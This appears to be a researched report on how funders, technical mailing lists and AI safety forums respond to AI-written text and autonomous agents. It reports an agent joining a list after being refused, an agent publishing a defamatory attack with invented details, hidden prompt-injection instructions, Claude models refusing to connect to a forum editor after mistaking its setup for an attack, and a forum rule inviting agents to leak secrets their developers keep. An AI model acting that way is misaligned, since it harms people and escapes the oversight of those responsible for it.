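| ERC | Refining or translating reviews, secure expansion of notes, background searches | No stated duty | None specified, though uploading may create commercial liability |
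| ARC | Grammar, spelling, formatting and readability | Yes, the ARC will ask | Removal of the assessment, further action after an investigation |

The ARC's disclosure rule lets it compare a suspicious report with what the assessor disclosed, but the rule still depends on assessors answering honestly. When a report is removed on suspicion alone, the assessor loses only the work, but the applicant may lose a favourable opinion from someone who had an LLM fix the grammar.

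### Funders that use AI themselves

Several funders are considering using AI openly. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to its assessment process, including a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant in the trial, but it will measure whether AI agrees with past decisions, not whether those decisions were right. UKRI will also hold more interviews for higher-risk awards, where applicants have to explain their ideas in person, and expand distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Distributed review spreads the work, but it gives more of it to people who have a deadline and a reason to finish quickly.

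Researchers have begun testing AI on past UKRI applications. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a project that tries LLMs in four roles, including rejecting weak proposals early and serving as a third reviewer. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two UKRI councils. The ranking by the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its average correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two human reviewers. Its correlation with a single member of the final panels was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. However, panel members usually read the same reviewers' reports before scoring, which would bring their scores closer together.

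Yusuf suggests that LLM scores could help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. That would be risky with a correlation of 0.26. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and a funder rejects the half that the model ranks lowest, it will discard about 41% of the applications that reviewers would put in their top half, compared with 50% if it chose at random. Even if the funder rejects only the bottom tenth, about three in ten of those rejected will come from the reviewers' top half. Gemma is small and old, and current models would probably do better, but funders can run a model like it on their own computers without sending confidential applications to anyone.

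CRANE used an AI tool to screen grant proposals without waiting for such trials. It had up to £580,000 of UKRI money to distribute, in grants of at most £50,000. The tool rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (25 September 2026). Nothing published suggests how accurate the tool was.

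CRANE's call document warned that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", but added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. Applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read every proposal. Those whom the tool rejected had no reviewer to hold accountable, and were rejected before the panel made its ranking. After protests from academics, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). By then it was 5 October, more than three weeks after CRANE had planned to announce the results, so the triage probably lost more time than it saved.

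## What happens when AI agents join technical communities?

Few AI agents have openly joined technical communities. In the two best-documented cases, both from 2026, other members knew the newcomer was an AI but couldn't find out who was running it. On the mailing lists of standards bodies, most of the trouble seems to come from people who paste LLM text into messages under their own names. Those lists now take more effort to read, and some members have begun to wonder which other members are real people.

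### An agent that joined Air-L after a refusal

In October 2026, an AI agent called Velvet Vale introduced itself on the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) list and asked whether an openly identified AI could take part in an intellectual community "without claiming human status". It described itself as able to form opinions and write messages without a person scripting every sentence, though still under human oversight. It said it had told the list's owner that it was an AI when it asked about membership, and it promised to stop posting if members didn't want it there.

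AoIR, the list's owner, told the agent in early September that it wasn't welcome, according to Kettemann in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*. The agent subscribed anyway through the list's automatic sign-up and read for weeks without posting. When it introduced itself in its first message, it didn't mention the refusal. AoIR removed it within hours, citing accountability and consent.

More than 100 replies followed in two days, most of them critical. Ethics committees worldwide refer to AoIR's ethical guidelines, and its members now suspected they were somebody's research subjects. Alex Hanna replied within 20 minutes, refusing consent to an AI agent "ingesting" the list's messages. Another member searched the web for the agent's creator, found nothing and left the list, according to the Chinese outlet Zimubang's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026). She didn't want to be part of an experiment she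 knew nothing about, and worried that someone would store her old messages and use them for other purposes.

A third member emailed the agent to ask who ran it and got a name in reply. Nobody seems to have confirmed the name. An LLM can make up a name, and an operator can tell it to give a false one, so the reply is very weak evidence of who ran the agent. Kettemann assumes that a private individual set it up, probably with a loose instruction to follow relevant academic debates.

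The objection about consent is weaker than it seems. Air-L's archive is public, and Kettemann points out that programs could already copy it to train language models, and nobody on the list had protested. Removing the agent didn't stop it from reading the archive either. Kettemann suggests that members reacted more strongly to Velvet Vale because it behaved almost like a colleague, with a name and a research interest, whereas a program that copies archives goes unnoticed. That may be part of the explanation, but AoIR had also refused this agent, which then professed respect for the community's right to choose its members. Kettemann considers this the real ethical breach.

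A good argument for letting such agents in is Kettemann's observation that a community that excludes open agents may end up rewarding hidden ones. If Velvet Vale had used an ordinary human name and never mentioned AI, it might well still be on the list. But it disclosed only that it was an AI agent, so members still didn't know who had set it up, why, or what would happen to the messages it had read. A list could reasonably admit agents if a named person takes responsibility for each one, which is close to what Julian Hopkins asked for in the first reply.

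### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An agent can do more harm than an unwelcome introduction does. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had been receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they had made a rule that any new code must involve a human who understands it. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, explains this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post reprinted by the AI Incident Database.

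The agent had picked a task labeled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). It replaced a slow function with a faster equivalent in three places and measured a 36% fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was for human contributors.

Projects usually set aside easy tasks so that newcomers can learn how to contribute. A maintainer could have made this change in minutes if speed were all that mattered, and accepting it from an agent would have used up the task without training anyone. The agent argued that the code should be judged by its content, regardless of who contributed it. That seems reasonable because anyone can time a piece of code, but it overlooks the task's purpose of training newcomers.

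The agent then searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had made similar improvements, including one that gave a 25% speed-up. It published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity, and linked to the post from the closed request. According to the agent's later account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), all this took about two hours. Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Shambaugh said the blog post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

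Shambaugh replied that such personal attacks would normally get a contributor banned immediately, and users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted the comment with approval. But a ban does little to stop an operator who can give the agent a new account the same day.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars withdrew the article, and its named reporter apologised and took responsibility. In his Shamblog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and could press for a correction. He had no such recourse against the agent.

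The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and described it as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, The Shamblog reports. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After people objected to the attack, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running.

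The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because he had expected some of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

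One Hacker News commenter proposed holding operators legally liable for an agent's messages as if they had written the messages themselves. Another agreed, because otherwise anyone could write something defamatory and blame it on an agent. This seems right, and a court wouldn't need to decide how independently the agent had acted. But Shambaugh still can't tell a court who the operator is, and the software the agent ran on doesn't require anyone to register.

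### Was someone directing the agent?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours into that period.

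The account was active for 59 hours straight, so software was almost certainly running it. But the record would look the same if the operator had sent a single instruction to attack Shambaugh. As further evidence that the agent acted alone, Shambaugh cites the speed of the research, differences between the agent's prose and the operator's, and the absence of further attacks, which a troll would probably have wanted. But the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and nobody can check the personality file they published. One reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack was too unlike the agent's other posts to have come from the agent alone. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is only a reasonable guess.

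*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the largest attempt to tell independent agents from those directed by people. It uses 226,938 posts from the first two weeks of Moltbook, a forum that opened to AI agents in January 2026 and said it excluded humans. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun. An OpenClaw agent wakes at a fixed interval, which for Moltbook was at least four hours, then reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular times.

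Li measured how regularly an agent posted by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by their mean. For example, an agent with gaps of 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 hours would have a mean of 4 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.63 and a coefficient of about 0.16. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours would have the same mean, but a standard deviation of 6 hours and a coefficient of 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

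Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. An agent doesn't have to post every time it checks the site. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its checks, the coefficient of variation will be about √(1 − *p*), even if no person interferes. An agent that posts on half its checks would score about 0.71 and count as ambiguous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of them. The method therefore probably misses many agents that nobody was directing. If an operator switches off their computer at night, the timing becomes more irregular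 still, enough to push some of these agents into the human-influenced group.

Regular posting doesn't prove independence either. A person can schedule prewritten messages, and Li acknowledges that an operator could fake the pattern. The agents classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, which is hard to explain by a check every four hours. Some may have been running on simpler scripts.

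Li had no agents whose independence was known from the start, so the main test of the method relied on a security breach that took Moltbook offline. Every agent then needed new login details from its operator. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that the human-influenced ones came back first. Yet Li also reports that over the first three days 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous, and explains this by saying that such agents needed no reconnecting and so resumed before the others, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

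The study also leaves out the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times, so Li's 54% is a share of the more active agents. "Human-influenced" covers anything from a person writing the post to a person telling the agent to say something, so the figure doesn't show that people wrote the posts. Shambaugh nonetheless cites the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots.

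Security researchers found more direct evidence of human involvement. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but its unsecured database showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them. The same flaw let anyone post as any agent.

Li's test would be of little use on a mailing list, because most members post only now and then, usually in reply to somebody else, so even an agent running on its own would look irregular. Comparing several accounts is more promising. Li found four accounts that had written about three in ten of the comments in the data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which is strong evidence of a common script. A moderator who suspects that one operator is behind a group of accounts, as Ben Roberts did on the AFRINIC list, could look for similarly short gaps, though these wouldn't reveal the operator's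 name.

### Readers' time at the IETF

Most suspicious messages on standards lists come from accounts with a known person behind them. On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained to the general discussion list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) about "AI slop" in several of its working groups. He had seen badly thought-out emails that looked pasted from an LLM. When others pointed out the mistakes, the senders replied with peculiar politeness, either admitting the misunderstanding or denying that anything had been wrong. Hilliard suspected that people were using an LLM to read a group's messages and write the answers, perhaps with a little steering.

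He thought LLMs were useful for people who struggle with English, and he didn't object to them as such. But he worried that replies take less effort to generate than to deal with, and he expected this to burn out the people who review complex documents and share what they know.

In reply, Moriarty (2026) described a rule that a teacher can't be the first person to read a student's assignment. It would be a good rule for mailing lists too, because it puts the work of checking back on the sender and applies equally to someone who writes carelessly without an LLM.

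The thread grew to more than 80 messages, nearly half of them about disclosure. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose that they had used AI to write an Internet-Draft, a document that may later become a standard. He probably wouldn't have required it for emails. A rule like that would not have covered the messages Hilliard was complaining about.

Levine (2026), in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, doubted that the rule would work even for drafts. He expected the people whose drafts suffered most from LLM writing to lie about it. Some would know too little English to understand the rule, and others might work for an employer that pays a bonus for each document the IETF publishes. Levine still thought the IETF could ask, as long as it was prepared for people not to comply. His second group is the bigger problem, because a translated notice would help the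 first. If the most careless authors are also the least likely to disclose, readers who assume that unlabelled drafts are human work will be misled about the drafts that most need a warning.

Chong Feng used AI to express ideas in a message to an IETF mailing list. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin called the message LLM-generated and stopped engaging. The two later tried to work out their disagreement in a joint document, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), in which each set out their own side.

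Farrell worries most that people using these tools seem never to ask what somebody else meant. He suspects that the LLM picks a likely meaning and answers as if it were certain, which could turn a small ambiguity into a serious misunderstanding. Some messages also arrive sooner than a person could have written them. A reader can't tell how much thought the sender has put in, so Farrell thinks the only rational response is to treat such messages as spam. He admits that this won't work if most people adopt the tools, or if the tools improve until nobody can recognise their output.

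Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, describes a routine for writing messages with an AI assistant. The assistant scans the mailbox for relevant threads, and Feng reads the original messages and decides what to think. The assistant may then argue the opposite case to test that view. It drafts the English only after that, and Feng checks over several rounds that the draft says what Feng meant. The drafts tend to hedge between two positions, so Feng often has to restore a firmer view. Feng sends every message personally.

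The positions in these emails are Feng's, but the assistant wrote most of the wording. In that sense they are AI-generated text, like Hilliard's slop, and a detector would probably treat both alike. They differ in the work Feng does before sending them. Readers can't see that work, so Feng describes it openly to anyone who asks. This persuaded Farrell to write a document with Feng, but few readers will go to such trouble over a stranger's email.

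Feng sums up the routine as "Humans originate. AI executes." and supports it by arguing that AI systems can't come up with anything really new. That claim is out of date, but the routine doesn't depend on it. Even if an LLM had better ideas than Feng, other participants would still want to know what Feng thinks and is prepared to defend.

The two still disagree about whether it would be good for AI-written messages to lose their recognisable style. The change would spare people like Feng from being ignored for their choice of tool, but readers would lose their quickest way of deciding what to skip. Other IETF participants said they judge a message partly by its sender's familiar voice, which an LLM replaces. LLM use also makes it harder to tell whether a poorly informed newcomer is willing to learn.

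Participants disagreed about remedies too. One thought that compulsory declarations would become like cookie banners, so common that nobody reads them. Another suggested publishing guidance for people to give their AI agents, such as to put the main point first and check claims before posting. That could help with length and jargon, but only among people who care enough to use it.

Farrell and Feng also warn of a new kind of attack, in which a participant could hide instructions for AI tools that read the list in a part of an email that the public archive doesn't display. An attacker might use this to influence what other members' assistants write. Conferences similarly hide instructions in papers to catch reviewers who upload them to an LLM. Farrell and Feng's firmest recommendation is that the IETF develop guidelines for AI use in discussions. They fear that without such guidelines, confidence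 in its email discussions "may evaporate".

### Suspicion and withdrawal at the W3C

The Credentials Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) works on ways for people to prove facts about themselves online. By February 2026, its members had trouble telling who was human on their own mailing list. Filip Kolarik complained that some messages read like summaries rather than considered positions. Manu Sporny, a longstanding member, replied that people had privately wondered whether some newcomers were bots. "They're not, I've met some of them", he wrote, but he found it hard to tell where the person's opinion ended and an LLM's began.

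Meeting someone can show that they exist, but not who wrote their emails. The suspicion had some basis, since an agent called Morrow has taken part in W3C threads on agent authorization. But colleagues now doubted that the people Sporny had met were real, and those people may never have heard about it. Anyone who learns of such a doubt can do little to answer it by email. Sporny used LLMs for other work but avoided drafting emails with them, because readers reacted badly even when the points were good.

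Rowat (2026) started a thread, then left it because he thought he might be watching two bots talk to each other. He later thought that not knowing was probably worse than either answer would have been. He had followed three recent exchanges in which someone offered an LLM's solution. Each time, another LLM's answer or an experienced member contradicted it, and the person or agent who had posted it either left or grudgingly suggested that both sides were right. Rowat still thought the LLM contributions were valuable and had led to new ideas, but it bothered him that they presented every conclusion as settled.

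The dispute returned in April. Engvall (2026), who had mostly read the list without posting, wrote that its discussions seemed to "inevitably degenerate to chatbots arguing with each other". Companies plan products around where a standard seems to be heading, and he could no longer tell that from the list. He suspected that AI had written some of the replies in the group's thread about AI. Engvall asked members to consider either moving to a channel that would be harder for agents to use or adopting a strict code of conduct with no tolerance for slop.

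Sporny (2026) didn't think any online channel could keep AI out in the near future, because the technology uses "humans as a conduit". A login check or bot test stops a program from posting, but it doesn't stop a member from pasting in a program's text. He advised Engvall to ignore the slop, as he did, deleting far more messages than he used to. Only about a tenth of the ideas on the list would lead to anything anyway. He accepted that the group would lose very good people if there was too much noise.

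This advice suits someone with Sporny's experience, who can often tell from a few lines whether an idea has a chance. It is harder for an observer like Engvall to follow, and riskier for newcomers, whose messages are most likely to be deleted by mistake. Hameed (2026) argued that the open list had worked before because people could only research and write so much. In a later message, quoted in Karp (2026), he asked how the group could make authorship easier to verify without restricting who takes part, but nobody in the exchange had a good answer.

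Sporny recommended the groups that meet every week to build something as places for better discussion. He described their conversations as messy but very human, sometimes with months of argument over a name. IETF participants told Farrell and Feng that meetings, in person or online, might help expose people who rely on an LLM to do their thinking. Live conversation makes it much easier to find out whether someone understands what they have proposed. But it is harder for people who write English better than they speak it, or who would have to join at three in the morning. An open mailing list was often the easiest way for them to take part.

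## How have AI safety forums responded?

The main AI safety forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, both accept AI-generated text if it is labelled. LessWrong makes authors label it, and its software rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text. The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose AI text, but so many disclosed too much or too little that a detector has applied the labels since July 2026. At least two LessWrong authors have confirmed publishing AI-generated posts that readers had thought were human-written. Nobody has shown that an autonomous agent did the same.

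### Where people argue about AI safety

LessWrong started in 2009 as a group blog about reasoning well, and its members were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI years before most universities took an interest. The team that runs LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, and the forum doesn't seem to have separate rules on AI writing. The EA Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. Its members discuss AI safety alongside global health and animal welfare.

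Researchers use these sites because they can publish an unfinished argument in a day and get criticism from other specialists in the comments. Much of what they write there wouldn't suit a journal. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, has used LessWrong to propose a direction for his field and to advise people on how to enter it. Readers can't check advice like that the way they would check a proof, so they judge it partly by who is giving it.

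### A minute for every 50 words

LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI writing on 24 March 2025, after its moderators noticed more and more submissions that looked AI-written. Established users could have an LLM help with a post, but they had to add significant value to what it produced, vouch for everything in the result and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". They could share raw LLM output in a labelled, collapsed section. First-time writers couldn't use any AI-written text.

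The writer Gwern had proposed something similar in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, arguing that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. A typical reader reads 50 words in about 12 seconds, so LessWrong was asking the author to spend about a minute on them, roughly five times one reader's effort.

Moderators can see a post's style, however, but not how long its author spent on it or how sincerely the author vouches for it. In November 2025, an established user published a post of about 1,000 words on NATO's military edge, and a reader complained that it was indistinguishable from unedited ChatGPT output. The author confirmed that an LLM had written the prose from a handwritten draft containing every technical point. The author had assumed that everyone used AI to write and didn't consider it worth mentioning. The rule required 20 minutes' work on a post of that length,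 and the author reported spending at least three hours, but the post still broke the rule on style.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that an LLM adds a good deal when it turns a draft into prose. Readers use qualifiers and connecting words to judge how sure the writer is and how one point supports another, and if the LLM chose those words, readers can't know whether the author meant them. This is a good answer to the common defence that the LLM only made the text flow. But it doesn't show that this author failed to check those words, and three hours would have been plenty of time to do it.

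The style rule was also hard on people writing in a second language. One commenter, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, relied on an LLM to catch mistakes and couldn't promise that the result wouldn't look AI-written. The moderators refused to make exceptions because they would have had to investigate each writer's reasons, and because many readers stopped reading LLM prose whatever the reason for it. They later advised second-language writers to draft in their own language and have an LLM translate word for word, without improving anything. In their experience, this usually produces readable text that doesn't set off the detector.

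### Labelled blocks and automatic rejection

A year later, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators conceded that the first policy had gone wrong. They described the style rule as effectively a ban on LLM use, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently on existing users". Established users' posts went live without review, so moderators might never have looked at them.

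Moderators had also expected to lose their ability to recognise AI text by eye. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a moderator reported that newer models had made AI submissions much harder to spot in the few minutes available for each new user. Detection software has had less trouble with newer models.

The March 2026 policy requires "LLM output" to go in a special block that names the model. The term covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it, and human text an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't cover human text an LLM lightly edited, code, or facts and arguments that an author found with an LLM's help but wrote up personally. Borrowing whole phrases from an LLM counts as output, but picking up a useful term doesn't.

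LessWrong now runs posts by established users, as well as newcomers, through its AI detector and automatically rejects any that score above a threshold. The moderators lowered the threshold when they made this change. Text inside the blocks for labelled AI content doesn't count towards the score. The written rules are therefore looser, since users can include AI text in the body of a post if they label it, but enforcement is much stricter for established users who had been ignoring the old policy.

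Newcomers gained little from the change. The moderators treat a first post somewhat like a job application, and they warned that they would probably reject one made up mostly of LLM blocks.

The moderators based the policy on the argument that LLM text isn't the poster's testimony. They also worried that an LLM asked to improve a draft often adds qualifiers or swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and that its smooth style makes these changes easy to miss.

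The moderators didn't define how much revision counts as substantial, saying only that they would know it when they saw it. Writers who are unsure can message the moderators before publishing, which is fair to writers but adds to the work that the automatic system was supposed to reduce.

### Would a label make good work look worthless?

Nanda objected that the new rule seemed to cover several of his most widely read posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. To him, a label on such a post would read as "LLM slop which you should ignore". If the rule had applied earlier, he would have broken it or published on a personal blog instead. He suggested that authors choose a tag from a scale of LLM involvement.

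The reply was that a tag such as "50% AI written" wouldn't help, because LessWrong authors often report their own reactions, such as surprise at a result, and a reader of a half-AI post couldn't tell which of those reactions anybody had actually had. Nanda then asked whether it would be enough for authors to stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had been surprised by how badly people judged whether they met it. Users with high karma, the score they earn from readers' votes, misjudged this less often than newcomers but still too often.

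The moderator gave no examples, but another commenter's experience later provided one. The commenter had dictated two thirds of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and thought the results no worse than their normal writing. When they reread the results, they found them "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had explained too little for readers new to the subject. The example shows how easily a writer can approve fluent text that isn't ready, but it isn't evidence that Claude changed the commenter's meaning.

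Nanda didn't have to label his posts after all. Habryka hadn't been thinking of dictation when the team wrote the policy, and he was happy to leave transcripts unlabelled if the LLM had edited them only lightly. All four posts that Nanda linked to scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector. This outcome was sensible, but it means that in practice, unlike under the written policy, authors can use an LLM quite heavily without labelling it if neither the detector nor a moderator can tell. That favours people who write well enough to remove every trace of the LLM, though they probably need its help least.

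Raymond Arnold, a moderator who posts as Raemon, wanted to discourage LLM writing more firmly because he feared it would corrode LessWrong's culture. He was less bothered by false first-person statements than by the loss of an unspoken promise that each sentence is worth reading and adds to the conversation. He thought more than three quarters of LessWrong's users would be wrong to rely on LLMs for much of their writing, though he had no objection to Nanda's method. He had already seen clearly LLM-written posts reach about 20 karma. Votes alone won't protect the forum if inattentive readers can upvote such posts.

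Arnold also wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that nobody skimming a post could mistake them for the author's own words. Habryka had made them subtle, with little more than a different typeface and the model's name, because he expected authors to avoid a conspicuous label. Many readers couldn't see where the blocks ended. One nearly complained that the announcement broke its own policy before noticing that its AI-written part was in a block. Another liked the subtle design because authors would then use the blocks freely, "because then I'll know who to ignore". The reader was joking, but Nanda feared exactly this reaction, which gives authors a reason not to use a label that readers notice.

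AI-written text can still be well received when the AI is clearly credited. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, credited Claude with writing two posts that grew out of his long conversations with it. A commenter on the 2025 policy cited them as a success. Another said they had always found Kulveit's posts valuable, even when some sentences sounded like an LLM.

### Research that an LLM got wrong

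Some readers thought the moderators were regulating the wrong thing. One cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the wording. A post on solar storms supports their concern. Its author had used LLMs in the research, and LessWrong's moderators had singled it out as worth everyone's attention. A reader, Jeffrey Heninger, later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong".

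A moderator then accepted that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but thought its main argument was sound and the complaints about LLM research were misplaced. A careless author can also copy errors from a search engine. Under the 2026 policy, such a post wouldn't need any labels if its author wrote the sentences themselves. The policy lets readers know whose words they are reading, but they still have to check the facts.

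People interested in automating alignment research made the opposite complaint. One commenter argued that a researcher who spends weeks guiding an LLM to a good result shouldn't also have to overcome a label that groups the work with spam. The moderators replied that LLMs could do as much of the research as anyone liked, but a person should write it up or readers should be able to see that nobody had. They also thought, in early 2026, that LLMs couldn't yet produce useful alignment research largely on their own. That part of their answer becomes weaker as AI does more of the work, and they expected to rethink the policy if AI did most of it.

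### From disclosure to automatic labels at the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators wanted something less burdensome than LessWrong's blocks. Their first policy, from spring 2026, required authors to put a notice at the top of a post if an LLM had written much of it. The EA Forum (2026) presents this as a "liberal" middle course between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. A ban would have hurt writers who find LLMs helpful, and some readers don't mind AI text. But the moderators had also seen many posts that looked worth reading, and readers found out only after spending time on them that they contained a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

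Authors didn't use the notices as the moderators had hoped. Some conscientious authors who had used an LLM only for research, or not at all, added a notice anyway, and readers grew tired of the notices. Meanwhile, careless authors disclosed too little, opening low-effort AI posts with a claim that they had substantially edited and endorsed the text. A reader who relied on the notices could easily have trusted the wrong posts.

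On 3 July 2026, the moderators dropped the disclosure requirement. Pangram now scans every post for AI-written text, and the forum either leaves the post unlabelled or labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries leniently, so some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while the post is still a draft and can appeal it to the moderators. The scan doesn't cover comments or "quick takes" (short informal posts), though the moderators would still like people to mention AI use there.

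The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide who needed to disclose, and they found it "remarkably accurate". They gave no error rates, and they would rarely have noticed AI writing that Pangram wrongly labelled as human. Showing authors the label in advance spares honest ones a surprise, but it also lets someone reword an AI post until the label disappears.

The EA Forum moves low-quality posts off its front page, and the moderators say that fully AI-written ones are "overwhelmingly likely" to be among them. It judges posts by their quality and, unlike LessWrong, doesn't reject a post because of its score, so an AI-written post that people find useful can stay.

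Members disagreed about whether readers have a right to a label on LLM text. Nick Laing thought they did, because he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person. He compared labels to the ingredients list on a food packet. Another member answered that shoppers need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas readers can judge a text by reading it. Vasco Grilo, who doesn't use LLM text in his own posts, thought votes were enough as long as people were accountable for what they published.

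The food comparison is better than its critic allowed, because readers can judge an argument on the page but can't see whether the named author holds that view. Laing cared about this as much as about quality. A Pangram label only partly addresses this concern, because it reflects how a post is worded, not whose views it expresses. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's online team gave the example of a post on animal welfare technology that two people had talked through with an LLM. He considered it high quality and doubted that it would have existed without the LLM.

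Labels haven't stopped the flow of AI posts. After labels were introduced, one daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly from new accounts and with long, vague titles. This reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but kept opening AI-written posts, because the list of all posts didn't show the labels. A member who works more than 60 hours a week replied that proposals to delete AI posts had made them feel alienated from the community. They said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not writing at all.

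### How many AI posts do moderators reject?

Neither forum seems to have published a full count. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a moderator said the site was getting four or five LLM-written submissions a day. In November 2025, another moderator listed 12 from the previous 12 hours and said there had been more. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026, by one user's count. At 12 a day, there would have been about two AI-written submissions for every three posts accepted that month.

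These figures depend on the moderators' quick judgments of which posts an LLM wrote. They spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting about a dozen such posts, or roughly a minute each. Outsiders can review their decisions because LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* publishes rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason. But a reader who thinks a human wrote a rejected post can't prove it from the text, and nobody has published an audit.

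Undisclosed AI text is rarely confirmed, because confirmation usually requires the author to admit it, as the NATO post's author did. In March 2023, another LessWrong user published an AI-written critique of an idea in alignment research as an experiment, and it received some upvotes. These cases can't show how common the practice is, since they leave out authors who never admit it. In *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, a LessWrong reader reports at least four posts from 2026 that seemed to contain AI text, including one whose author also seemed to use it in replies to comments. The reader was judging by style, so these remain suspicions.

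In both confirmed cases, people posted the text. The daily reader of the EA Forum suspected that bots were signing up and posting on their own, but had no evidence beyond the number and style of the posts. A person pasting chatbot text into a new account would leave the same traces.

### When an AI agent may post

LessWrong has had a rule for agents since March 2025, and the moderators left it unchanged when they rewrote the rest of the policy. An agent can type text and press the submit button, but only in collaboration with a person who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouches for the result. The main author must be a person with an existing account. An agent that signed up on its own, as Velvet Vale did on Air-L, couldn't satisfy this rule even if it openly identified itself as an AI.

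Within those limits, LessWrong's 2026 editor lets agents comment on a draft or edit it directly if the author shares a link. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote part of the announcement this way, in a labelled block. One user later found that two newer Claude models refused to connect to the editor because they took the setup instructions for an attack.

The moderators made one exception to the requirement for a human collaborator, and addressed it to the agents themselves. An agent may submit a post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This holds even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The exception is more likely to apply to an AI that has no other copies, isn't publicly known to exist, and has abilities that match or exceed what most experts think possible.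 An agent that isn't sure whether it qualifies should contact a moderator.

The exception seems meant for something like an unreleased model that has learned of a danger its developer is hiding. One commenter pointed out that developers might block agents from visiting pages that encourage them to leak secrets, and suggested giving an email address as well. Another wanted the exception to cover information that would benefit animals or AI systems, even if it didn't help people.

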